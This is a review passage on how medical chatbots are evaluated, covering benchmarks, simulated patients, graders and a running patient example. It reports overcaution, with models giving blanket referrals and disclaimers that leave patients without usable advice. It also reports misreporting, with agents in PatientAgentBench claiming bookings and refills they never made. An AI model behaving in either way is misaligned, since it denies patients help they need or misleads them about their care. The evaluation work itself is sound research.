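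*MedClarify* (2026) reports that giving a model new facts is not enough to make it update its probabilities accordingly, and describes a diagnostic system that applies Bayes' rule as a separate step after each answer. The most detailed evidence on revision over time comes from intensive care. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used records of 2,000 patients at up to four points in their first day. At each point, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, using either the current data alone or the current data and its previous estimate.

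Giving the main model, Qwen3-8B, its previous estimate made its new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose in all eight models, though by only 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. In a second experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and made up the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points.

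An earlier estimate could reasonably have some influence on a new one if it contained information that the new data lacked. Here it added little, because the new data covered the previous 24 hours and so included nearly everything behind the earlier estimate. A model that relies on both counts some of the evidence twice. This suggests that a chatbot with a memory should store the dated facts behind Ruth's 9% and recalculate the risk, instead of storing only the figure.

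The main model also changed its estimate more after bad news than after good news. Strongly worsening breathing measurements raised the estimate by 45 points, while equally strong improvements lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained for moderate and strong evidence after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this. In Ruth's case, the same tendency would leave the estimate of her risk too high after the clear scan. Missing a recurrence is worse than raising a false alarm, which justifies advising a check even when the probability is low, but not overstating the probability.

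Warning the model that its previous estimate might be wrong or out of date slightly reduced that estimate's influence, but the average error rose by 0.4 points.

These results may not carry over to the chatbots that patients use. The models were small to medium-sized, and the main one was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. Models with better estimates might revise them differently. The setting was also intensive care over a period of hours, with no conversation. Even so, the design would work for testing stronger models on cases like Ruth's, with a repeated symptom or an irrelevant remark as a control. Zeng and Zhang included such controls, and the model's estimates hardly changed.

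### When caution leaves the patient without advice

Safety rubrics tend to reward careful wording. *RubRIX* (2026), a rubric for replies to caregivers, faults them for insufficient hedging and for absolute predictions about how an illness will progress. *WildSEEK* (2026) gives no credit for personalised high-stakes guidance without a disclaimer or a referral to a professional. These requirements are sensible, but a model can meet many such criteria with one sentence that fits any question.

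In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models answered questions about mental health cases. They recommended a professional in 95% of replies when a patient or caregiver was asking, and in 66% when a clinician asked about the same cases. Advice that appears in nearly every reply gives a patient no information about whether her own problem is urgent. Compare two replies to Ruth's back pain:

- "Back pain has many causes and everyone is different. I'm not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional if you are concerned."
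- "Most back pain after breast cancer is harmless, but yours is new and has lasted three weeks, so ring your cancer team this week. If your legs become weak or numb, go to hospital the same day."

Both replies refer her to a professional, and a rubric that checked only for hedging and referral would pass both. But the first leaves her to decide whether she is "concerned" enough, which is the judgment she wanted help with.

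Cautious wording does not guarantee safe advice. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests how models respond when patients press them to approve something unsafe. It found that many unsafe replies mentioned the risk or recommended professional care but still gave conditional permission. The grader therefore has to score what the reply allows the patient to do.

Excessive caution can also do harm. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it can feed health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder by encouraging repeated symptom checks and unnecessary appointments. Their test covered only three chatbots and 21 questions, which two of the researchers wrote from their experience of the disorder. Two raters agreed only moderately on how to label the replies. The test shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

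Dropping the referrals would be worse. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South and classed 128 as unsafe. In 56 of those, the model omitted a referral the patient needed or did not recommend urgent care in a probable emergency.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that hedges help when they appear on messages that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only to messages known to be wrong. People's acceptance of wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the model chose where to hedge, it hedged 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones, and the effect on acceptance was not statistically significant.

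A test for patients could therefore use pairs of cases that call for different amounts of caution. In one, Ruth has had new back pain for three weeks. In the other, her back was stiff for a day after she moved furniture and now feels normal. If a chatbot tells her to ring her cancer team in 95% of runs of each case, its caution doesn't depend on her symptoms. If it tells her to ring about the three-week pain, but to ring about the stiffness only if it returns and lasts, she can use its answer to decide whether to ring.

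## Whether the patient understands and the task gets done

Advice to ring the cancer team helps Ruth only if she understands it and makes the call. A *task-oriented evaluation* scores whether the patient understood the advice, made a safe decision and completed the action. Most of the tests described so far score the reply instead, for example on whether it is accurate, complete and clear. A better reply makes a better result more likely but does not guarantee it.

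### How a complete and accurate reply can fail

Suppose Ruth asks about side effects before her first chemotherapy session, and the chatbot sends her a page on nausea, mouth sores, hair loss, tiredness and infection. The paragraph on infection includes instructions to ring the hospital's 24-hour number if her temperature reaches 38 °C, and not to take paracetamol first because it can hide a fever. It also includes an explanation of why a fever is urgent during treatment. Everything on the page is correct and nothing important is missing, so a grader with a rubric would give it full marks.

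Three weeks later, at eleven at night, Ruth has a temperature of 38.4 °C. She remembers that the page on side effects mentioned fever and concludes that a fever is normal. She takes two paracetamol, as she always has, and goes to bed after her temperature drops to 37.6 °C. The instruction that would have sent her to hospital was in the middle of a long list she had read weeks earlier.

Even if she had understood the instruction, something could have gone wrong later.

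| What a test could score | What counts as success | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | The page is accurate and complete | Ruth thinks a fever is a normal side effect |
| Her understanding | She can say that 38.4 °C means ringing at once | She doesn't want to bother anyone at midnight |
| Her decision | She chooses to ring that night | She rings the daytime clinic and gets an answering machine |
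| Her action | She reaches the night nurse and goes to hospital | The hospital is slow to treat her |

The lower rows matter more to Ruth, but the chatbot has less control over them. If an evaluator scored only how soon she received treatment, a slow emergency department would lower a good chatbot's score. Recording all four stages avoids this by showing where each patient's progress stopped. If most patients understand the rule but don't ring, a clearer explanation won't help, and the chatbot should ask what is holding them back.

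### Teach-back

Clinicians can use *teach-back* to check a patient's understanding before she goes home. The clinician explains one point, asks the patient to repeat it in her own words, corrects any mistake and asks again until she gets it right. This works better than asking "Do you understand?", because a confused or embarrassed patient can say yes. Clinicians usually present teach-back as a check on their own explanation, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

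Ruth might pass a weak version of this check by repeating "ring if it's 38 or more". A question about a specific situation is harder to answer by rote: "It's eleven at night, your thermometer says 38.4, and you have paracetamol in the cupboard. What do you do?" If she says she would take two and see how she feels in the morning, the chatbot has found the mistake in time to correct it.

An evaluator can also use teach-back by scoring the patient's answer. A rubric that only rewards asking the question would give credit even if the chatbot ignored a wrong answer. The evaluator should repeat the question days later. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DischargeSim*, cite studies in which 40% to 80% of patients forgot or misunderstood their instructions shortly after leaving hospital. They add that evaluations of language models seldom include teach-back, although clinicians regard it as good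 practice.

### Giving a simulated patient a quiz

DischargeSim tests how well a model explains instructions to hospital patients before they go home. Yao and colleagues used 49 discharge notes from the MIMIC-IV hospital records and had 18 models play the clinician. GPT-4o mini played patients who differed in schooling, health literacy and emotional style. Each conversation covered six topics, including medicines, follow-up appointments and reasons to return to hospital.

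The simulated patient then took a multiple-choice exam based on the conversation alone. Students had drafted 5 to 10 questions per case, and medical experts revised them. An automated grader, DeepSeek-V3, also rated the conversations from 1 to 5. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model in the clinician's role | Language and delivery | Human-centred communication | Coverage of the six topics | Patient's exam score |
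|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.07 | 4.28 | 4.96 | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.69 | 3.94 | 4.64 | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.32 | 3.66 | 4.56 | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.03 | 4.26 | 4.32 | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.98 | 4.16 | 4.03 | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.47 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 52.9% |

The grader rated GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B well above the small Llama 3.1 8B for delivery and communication, but the small model's patients did better in the exam. A developer who chose between these models by conversation quality would have picked one that taught patients less effectively. Across the published averages for all 18 models, exam scores correlate more strongly with coverage (about 0.92) than with human-centred communication (about 0.69).

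A correlation of 0.92 also suggests that the simulated patient absorbs nearly everything it reads, so the exam adds little to a check of what the clinician said. The scores also overstate learning. Each question has one right answer, one plausible wrong answer and one irrelevant answer, so a patient who learned nothing could score about 50% by ruling out the irrelevant answer and guessing. The weakest model scored 52.9%, so it may have taught its patients almost nothing.

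*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) replaced the multiple-choice exam with open questions. It used 320 cases from the same database, 20 from each of 16 disease groups. Llama 3.3 70B played patients who were neutral, anxious, distrustful, conscientious or prone to playing down their symptoms. Another model checked the patient's lines and corrected or rejected any that were out of character. Eight models acted as the educator, and each taught every case five times.

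After the conversation, the simulated patient answered six questions, such as which symptoms should bring it back to hospital. The grader, Gemma 4 31B, scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 against the discharge note. Before the questions, the researchers removed the diagnosis, treatments and medical history from the patient's instructions so that it could not earn points by repeating them.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 0.70 for topics covered and 0.72 for comprehension. The coverage score is probably too low, because the checklist asks about procedures even in cases that involved none. Conversation quality was again a poor guide to what patients learned. MedGemma 27B came within 0.1 points of the GPT-5 models on all four ratings of conversation quality, but its patients scored only 0.50 for comprehension. Qwen3-4B had the least natural conversations, rated 2.42 out of 5 against MedGemma's 4.55,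 but its patients scored slightly higher for comprehension, at 0.55.

Coverage did not determine comprehension here either. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-32B covered about the same share of the topics (0.66 and 0.65), but their patients' comprehension scores were 0.67 and 0.52. Open questions may therefore reveal differences in teaching that a multiple-choice exam does not.

### Whether the quiz predicts what people understand

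Jang and colleagues recommend their benchmark as a screening step before tests with people. They do not present its score as a measure of what real patients learn, and they have not compared it with real encounters. There are several reasons to be cautious even about using it for screening.

The simulated patient can see the whole conversation when it answers the quiz, while Ruth has to remember what she read, possibly weeks later and with a fever. The quiz can therefore show whether the conversation contains the answer, but it provides little evidence about whether a patient would remember it.

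The simulated patient also seems to have little trouble with difficult text. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano wrote at about a US tenth-grade reading level, well above the recommended sixth to eighth grade. Their patients still had the second- and third-highest comprehension scores, even though half of the 320 patients were supposed to have low health literacy. Better content may have made up for the harder language, but real people with low literacy would probably have understood less.

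A low score can mislead too. With GPT-5.5 as educator, comprehension fell from 0.80 for neutral patients to 0.53 for distrustful ones. Across the models, distrustful patients scored low mainly because they failed to restate their diagnosis. A person who distrusts her doctor can usually repeat the diagnosis, even if she thinks it is wrong. The model playing the patient kept its distrustful personality during the quiz, so it may have failed to restate the diagnosis because it was acting suspicious, not because it hadn't understood.

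The answer key also has gaps. In their instructions to one of the graders, Jang and colleagues estimate that the discharge notes omit about 69% of the warning signs that standard care requires. If a note doesn't mention fever and the educator adds it, the patient gets no extra credit for learning that warning sign, even though it could save her life.

The quiz is most useful for detecting what the chatbot left out. If a cooperative simulated patient can't say when to return to hospital after reading the whole conversation, a human patient is unlikely to learn it there. A high score shows only that a reader who forgets nothing could find the information in the conversation. People may do much worse, as they did in the British trial, where simulated patients made better choices.

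One experiment could show whether the quiz is good enough for comparing models. Volunteers would have the same conversations with the same eight models and answer the same six questions immediately and a week later. If their scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as the simulation did, developers could use the simulation to choose between models, even though its scores were too high. Neither benchmark includes such a comparison.

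### Writing for a particular reader

A chatbot can improve a patient's chances of understanding by adjusting its language. *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* (Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and Gemma 3 27B. Each model answered one question, "Which medical advice should I follow to improve my quality of life?", for one fictional patient based on an older American's survey data. The researchers asked for five levels of emotional sensitivity, from blunt to very reassuring, and three levels of literacy. They used three versions of the instructions for each combination, which produced 45 replies per model and 180 in total.

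Two of the researchers rated the replies, and the study reports the average difference between their ratings and the requested level. For literacy, on a scale from 0 to 2, the average error was at most 0.07. For emotion, on a scale from 0 to 4, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.47, and Gemma was the least consistent. So the models could write simply when told to, but were less reliable in tone.

The models did worse when they then had to identify the levels in their own replies. The average errors rose to between 0.53 and 1.13 for emotion, and reached 0.87 for literacy. The models often rated very simple or very blunt replies as closer to the middle of the scale than they were. Casino and colleagues worry that a chatbot might also fail to notice that a user needs simple language. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test how models judge a patient's messages.

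The replies also got longer as the requested level of emotional sensitivity rose. For an anxious patient with a fever, extra reassurance may delay the instruction she needs. No patients took part, so the study shows that models can produce different styles but not which style people understand best. To find out, researchers could give people with low literacy either the simple or the technical version of Ruth's fever instructions and ask what they would do at 38.4 °C.

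### When one wrong answer is enough

Preparing for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, is a good test case because the result is easy to observe. The patient has to change her diet days in advance and drink a laxative solution in two halves at set times. If she gets this wrong, the hospital may have to postpone the procedure. Kaumenova (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, reports that this happens with about 20% of such examinations at a large centre in Ohio. Some patients bring the second half of the solution with them, thinking they are supposed to drink it at the hospital.

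The study had five models coach simulated patients. Each model was given the full preparation instructions and generated 250 conversations of three to seven questions and answers, playing both the coach and the patient. Medically trained raters checked 50 conversations from each of four models. GPT-5.1 came out too late for this review and received only automated grades.

| Model | Correct replies | Conversations with every reply correct |
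|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.5% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 68.1% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 (automated grades) | 93.1% | 72.8% |

The columns differ mostly because the chance of at least one error grows with every reply, as it does with every turn of the stick-or-switch test. The o3 conversations that the raters checked averaged 4.6 replies, so if errors occurred independently, about 73% of the conversations (0.935 to the power of 4.6) would be error-free.

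Raters called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly lead to poor preparation, a cancelled appointment or a breach of the rules on medicines or fasting. They judged 11 of o3's 17 errors harmful, and 37 of Mistral's 114. The harmful errors were typically omissions, such as failing to say that the patient needs a driver or must avoid red and purple drinks the day before the procedure.

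Kaumenova also tried a safety filter, which replaced any reply that an automated grader judged wrong with advice to contact the hospital. It helped the weaker models, but reduced o3's harmful replies only from 10 to 9 out of 231. The study did not penalise the filter for replacing correct replies, although patients gain little from the chatbot if they still have to contact the hospital.

Patients may prepare correctly despite a wrong reply, because they have read the leaflet or ignore the chatbot, and may fail to prepare despite a correct one. The study measured neither understanding nor preparation. A hospital trial could measure both by randomly assigning patients to the chatbot or the usual leaflet, asking them the day before when they will drink the second half, and recording whether their examination goes ahead. Earlier research suggests that answering questions matters. According to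 Kaumenova, reminder apps, videos and text messages improved preparation only modestly, and the improvement disappeared when automated systems could not answer patients' questions.

### When the chatbot acts for the patient

Some chatbots can also book an appointment or request a prescription themselves. This removes some of the steps at which a patient can fail, but adds the risk that the chatbot takes the wrong action. PatientAgentBench, an Amazon benchmark that Vatanparvar and colleagues published in July 2026, tests such agents with 1,200 scenarios and 15 tools. The tools cover appointments, prescriptions, remote consultations and patient details, and they keep track of changes, so that, for example, a slot is no longer available once the agent has booked it.

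Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios, two-thirds of which involve several illnesses or medicines. The simulated patient has a story and a personality, such as cooperative, anxious, terse or sceptical. The agent can see the patient's record but not the story, so it has to ask about it. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns, with a limit of 15.

Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded every conversation. They could see the hidden story and a log of each tool the agent used, so they could check whether it had really made a booking it described. They applied 102 criteria, grouped into six dimensions:

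- task completion: whether the agent dealt with the patient's request
- clinical safety: whether it avoided harm, for example by checking for drug interactions
- workflow accuracy: whether it used the tools correctly and got the patient's agreement first
- triage quality: whether it asked enough questions and recommended the right level of care
- clinical helpfulness: whether it gave useful guidance suited to the patient
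- conversational quality: whether it was clear, brief and suitable in tone

Each dimension gets a score from 1 to 5, and 3 is a pass. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed on four of the dimensions.

| Model | Task completion | Workflow accuracy | Clinical safety | Triage quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 86 |
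| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 89 | 91 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 93 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 73 | 80 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 95 | 94 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 72 | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93 | 58 | 56 | 32 |

Vatanparvar and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how an agent can complete a task without triaging well. Two agents receive the same request and use their tools without error. One books an appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks first, notices a risk from the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent remote consultation. Both get the same score for workflow accuracy, but only the second does well on safety and triage. Ruth, for example, could die if she asked for an appointment because she felt hot and shivery during chemotherapy and the agent simply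 booked one for Thursday.

Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a similar pattern in the real results, scoring 95% for workflow accuracy and 36% for triage. All the models generally recognised obvious emergencies, but they did worse when a patient with a complicated history made a routine request, such as a refill or a change of pharmacy, because they often carried it out without asking any medical questions. Triage scores were also lower with sceptical, stoic and terse patients, who volunteer little information.

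The log showed failures that were not apparent from the replies alone. Some agents running on Claude models told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3. The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often reported bookings and refills it had never made. A patient who believes a false refill message may run out of medicine while waiting for the delivery.

The benchmark combines the six scores into a weighted average:

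$$\text{Overall} = \frac{2.0S + 1.6W + 1.4T + 1.4H + 1.0C + 0.9Q}{8.3}$$

Here *S* is clinical safety, *W* workflow accuracy, *T* triage, *H* helpfulness, *C* task completion and *Q* conversational quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score of 3.71 is well above the pass mark, but its triage average is only 2.66. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore advise developers to check each dimension separately rather than treat the overall score as proof of safety.

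To check the model graders, eight clinicians scored 75 conversations, with two to four of them rating each dimension. The graders came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the dimension. Clinicians came within one point of each other in 63% to 93% of cases. On triage, these rates were 84% for the graders and 70% between clinicians.

Agreement within one point is a loose standard when the pass mark is 3, because a 2 and a 3 count as agreeing even though one is a fail. The graders scored lower than the clinicians, by an average of 0.95 points on safety and 0.52 on triage. Adding half a point to Gemini 3.1 Pro's average triage score would lift it above the pass mark. The clinicians' sample deliberately included many extreme scores, so this correction may not apply to every conversation. Still, the pass rates depend heavily on how many questions a grader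 expects before a routine request, and clinicians seem to expect fewer.

Rewriting an agent's instructions can improve its triage without changing the model. When the researchers added rules on medical screening and safety, Claude Opus 4.8's average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.77 to 4.30. Claude Opus 4.8's workflow accuracy fell from 4.41 to 4.32. The researchers chose the changes using the benchmark's scores and explanations, so part of the gain may be specific to this test.

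## Simulated patients and automated graders as measuring instruments

Most of the simulated tests described so far depend on both a simulated patient and an automated grader. If the simulated patient tells the chatbot more than a real one would, or if the grader misses dangerous advice, the chatbot will look safer than it is.

### Building a simulated patient

A model given only one instruction, such as "play a woman with back pain", makes up every other detail, and those details may change each time. Researchers therefore build the patient in layers. A simulated Ruth in year 2 could have four layers.

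| Layer | Instructions for the simulated Ruth |
|---|---|
| Case facts | Back pain for three weeks, breast cancer two years ago, takes tamoxifen, no weakness in the legs |
| Disclosure | Opens with "is back pain normal at my age?" Mentions the cancer if asked about cancer, but answers no to "do you have any medical conditions?" |
| Emotion | Uneasy, and frightened if the chatbot brings up cancer without explaining why |
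| Manner of speaking | Short messages, no medical terms, sometimes answers only half of a question |

The *case facts* can come from hospital records, as in *PatientSim* (2025), or from transcripts. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 44 staged consultations about breathing problems to fill in a template covering details such as symptoms, medicines and family history. They instructed GPT-4o to make up any detail missing from a transcript. An invented job does little harm, but an invented allergy could change the right advice. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) divides each case into an opening message, a private list of facts for the patient, and material used only for scoring. The diagnosis belongs in the scoring material so that the simulated patient cannot reveal it.

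Rules for *disclosure* determine when the simulated patient reveals each fact. The template's rule was to state the main complaint first and mention other symptoms only when asked or when relevant. Zhu and colleagues use stricter rules in TeleMedBench, where the patient raises at most one new topic per message, and only when a condition in the script is met. If the case summary contradicts the underlying medical record, the patient follows the record.

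*Emotion* can be a fixed trait or change as the conversation goes on. *EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for palliative care training, has a separate component that adjusts the patient's emotions during the conversation.

A simulated patient's *manner of speaking* should change the wording of its replies but not the facts. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), the model playing the patient selects the relevant facts, rewrites them in the patient's style and uses the rewritten version in its reply. It also outputs the original facts, so a reviewer can check whether the rewording is only vague or actually false. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing triage chatbots, bases the patients' styles on real use. Local experts who run the chatbots read samples of earlier conversations, then reviewed the simulated conversations until they judged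 them representative. For a respiratory screening service in India, some simulated users wrote in Punjabi or mixed Hindi with English.

Long conversations also need a way to keep the patient consistent. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, gave the model the patient's profile, the ten most recent messages, and notes on what the patient had and had not disclosed, updated after every four clinician turns. Jang and colleagues' supervising model serves the same purpose without interfering with the tested chatbot.

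### Where simulated patients go wrong

The most serious fault of simulated patients is *excessive cooperation*. A 2025 study by Cook, Overgaard and colleagues, cited in the MedPI benchmark paper, found that GPT models playing patients were overly agreeable (31%), easily convinced (19%) and untroubled by a clinician's poor performance (18%). *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) points out that real patients often describe their symptoms vaguely and leave out important details unless asked.

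Simulated patients who communicate clearly can raise a chatbot's score considerably. *VeriSim* (2026) compared clear patients with "noisy" ones, who were harder to follow. The diagnostic accuracy of one general model, Qwen 2.5 72B, fell from 84.5% with the clear patients to 69.2% with the noisy ones, and its conversations took 34.5% more turns.

Simulated patients can also be too articulate. In a sample dialogue from Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, the clinician asks about a long list of symptoms, and the patient answers nearly every question in a full sentence that repeats the symptom, such as "No, I haven't had a sore throat." Most people would just say no. An articulate patient is also unlikely to misunderstand a question, so the test cannot show whether the chatbot would notice a misunderstanding.

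A third fault is *leaking the diagnosis*. A model told that the simulated Ruth has cancer in her spine may describe her pain in textbook terms, as "constant, worse at night and not relieved by rest". Withholding the diagnosis helps, but the other facts can still reveal it if they all point to the same disease. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) includes a form for rating whether a simulated psychiatric patient sounds like a person rather than a clinician or a case summary, and whether information comes out at a believable pace.

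Simulated patients also make false or fabricated statements. Two experts checked 1,094 turns of the GPT-4o patients' conversations and found such statements in 2.8% of the turns. The conversations averaged about 52 turns, so a typical one contained one or two of these turns.

### Whether people can tell the difference

Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive attempt at realistic simulated patients in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Verily Health, which has its own consumer health assistant. The team analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator has separate layers for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. When 15 human graders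 tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones, they were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Matos and colleagues used five patient personae and 1,164 clinician-graded cases to test how well four models judged urgency. They found that a patient's communication style could significantly change the triage result, which developers may miss if they test only with polite, fluent patients. However, a change in triage is not always a mistake by the chatbot. If a terse patient leaves out the stiff neck that goes with her headache, the chatbot has less reason to send her to hospital. Evaluators should record which facts the chatbot received, so they can distinguish a failure to ask from a failure to act on what the patient said.

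People's ability to tell a simulated patient from a human one depends partly on what they know to look for. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues showed 50 psychology students 20 dialogues, half with a human playing the patient and half with GPT-4o. The students identified 81% of the human dialogues but only 42% of the virtual ones. The researchers count the second figure, which is below chance, as passing the Turing test. But a student who answered "human" every time would score 0% on the virtual dialogues whatever they contained, so accuracy across both kinds is more informative. It was 55.0% for students without help and 68.3% for those who had read a short hint that computers tend to be more formal, avoid "um" and repeat words less.

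*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, published in November 2026, found lasting differences by measuring the language directly. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the patient in 21 of the staged consultations, responding to the original clinician's lines. All ten differed from the human players in several ways:

- Their replies were more closely tied to the clinician's last question, while people wandered more.
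- They used fewer interjections and fillers such as "oh" and "hmm". People averaged 1.12 per turn, and the models between 0.48 and 0.96.
- Their vocabulary was more varied, because people repeat themselves.
- They were less often neutral. Human replies were neutral 69.3% of the time, and the models' replies 18.3 percentage points less often, with more fear, disgust and sadness.

Human players used 12.9 words per turn, compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o and 36.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. No model was closest to the human players on every measure.

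These findings conflict less with those of Matos and colleagues than they seem to. The reference dialogues were transcripts of spoken interviews, and people type "um" to a chatbot far less often than they say it. The human patients were played by resident doctors, who were probably calmer than people who are ill, so a more fearful simulated patient might be closer to a real one. The researchers acknowledge that staged dialogue is an imperfect standard and that they did not check their measures against human judgments of realism.

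### Why passing for human is not enough

A realism test checks whether a person could have written a conversation. Predictive validity requires the chatbot's results with simulated patients to match its results with real ones. Suppose 40 of 100 women in Ruth's position would mention their cancer in the first message. A simulated Ruth who always mentions it would seem real in every conversation, because many real women do the same. But the chatbot would never have to ask her about cancer, so the test would not show whether it asks the 60 women in 100 who don't mention it at first.

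A simulated patient who speaks in stilted sentences would be easy to spot, but a test using her could still predict real results if she left out the cancer as often as real women do. Results also depend on what the patient does with the advice, which a grader cannot tell from a transcript. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients chose the right level of care more often than real participants did.

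Two studies outside medicine compared simulated users with people more directly. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its success rate with people. Switching only the simulated user's model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the agent's success rate by nearly nine points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. More capable models did not reliably simulate people more faithfully, so developers cannot assume that future models will solve the problem.

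Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults. PersonaChatBench keeps the clinical facts of 200 cases fixed and runs each with five personas and a neutral version. If a chatbot recommends hospital for the neutral patient and rest for a distrustful one who reports the same symptoms, it has a fault, however common distrustful patients are. Researchers need to check the simulator against people before claiming how often the fault will occur in practice.

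### MedPI

Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, combined simulated patients and automated graders in one large benchmark. All four researchers work at the company Lumos. MedPI has five layers:

1. *Patient packets* are artificial medical records with diagnoses, medicines, test results and dates.
2. *AI patients* are language models that turn the records into memories. After each message from the tested model, another model updates the patient's scores on 27 emotions, which influence what she remembers and says.
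3. The *task matrix* combines reasons for the visit, such as asthma or depression, with goals, such as a diagnosis or advice on medicines. It has 34 combinations in use.
4. The *evaluation framework* lists 105 dimensions, each scored from 1 to 4. Some apply to every conversation and others only to certain tasks.
5. *AI judges*, all from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, first write a discussion of the conversation as if they were a committee and then give the scores.

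Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, held 7,097 conversations with 366 patients. Half of the conversations had 13 messages or fewer. OpenAI's models scored highest in every broad area except communication, and GPT-5 scored between 60% and 70% in the core clinical areas. Most models did badly at *differential diagnosis* (weighing several possible causes). The OpenAI and Grok models scored 20% or less on managing questions, pacing the conversation and being concise, so a patient might have received long replies with too many questions at once.

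The percentages look worse than the underlying scores because Fajardo and colleagues convert the four-point scale so that 1 becomes 0%, 2 becomes 33%, 3 becomes 67% and 4 becomes 100%. GPT-5's 60% to 70% corresponds to an average of about 3, which counts as competent on the scale. Only 24 of the 366 patients came for a diagnosis, so the poor results on differential diagnosis may also come from a small part of the benchmark.

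Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well MedPI's judges agree with medical experts on its 105 dimensions. Language models played every role, and Gemini judges scored a Gemini model along with its competitors. The evidence that the simulated patients are realistic is the researchers' own observations, such as patients becoming confused by unexplained jargon. Lumos has released all the transcripts, so clinicians could score a sample and compare their scores with the judges'. Until someone does, MedPI is more useful for finding a model's possible weaknesses than for measuring how good it is.

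### Rubrics for one case and for every case

With a general rubric item such as "gathered the relevant history", a grader could give the chatbot full marks for asking Ruth seven sensible questions about her back pain, even if it never found out about her cancer. A case-specific item, such as "found out about Ruth's cancer", is harder to misjudge.

Narrow criteria also seem to give more consistent scores. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), case-specific items about observable behaviour were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings applied to all consultations.

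But clinicians who write case-specific rubrics do not necessarily agree on what matters. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, two for each. The rubrics graded clinical notes, so the results may not carry over to patient conversations. The notes were written by software from Canvas Medical, where several of the researchers work. Before writing a rubric, the clinician picked the best and the worst of several notes. The researchers accepted the rubric only if an automated grader scored the best note above the worst in every comparison across three scoring runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so the check revealed that nearly half failed to reproduce their own author's preference.

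In the later experiments, Shah and colleagues compared how two clinicians' rubrics ranked the same ten notes. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.43. At 0.4, ignoring ties, the two rubrics put about 70 of every 100 pairs of notes in the same order. Rubrics written by a language model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics slightly better than those agreed with each other, at 0.42 to 0.46, and cost about a thousandth as much. By then most notes scored close to 100%, which left little difference to rank and probably lowered the agreement between clinicians.

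More detailed scoring criteria do not help if a model has to supply the detail. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders could recognise replies to patients that left out important information. The graders used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question. Performance was measured by *AUC*, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen complete reply a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. The graders' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians using these scores to catch 90% of the incomplete replies would have had to read at least 90% of all replies.

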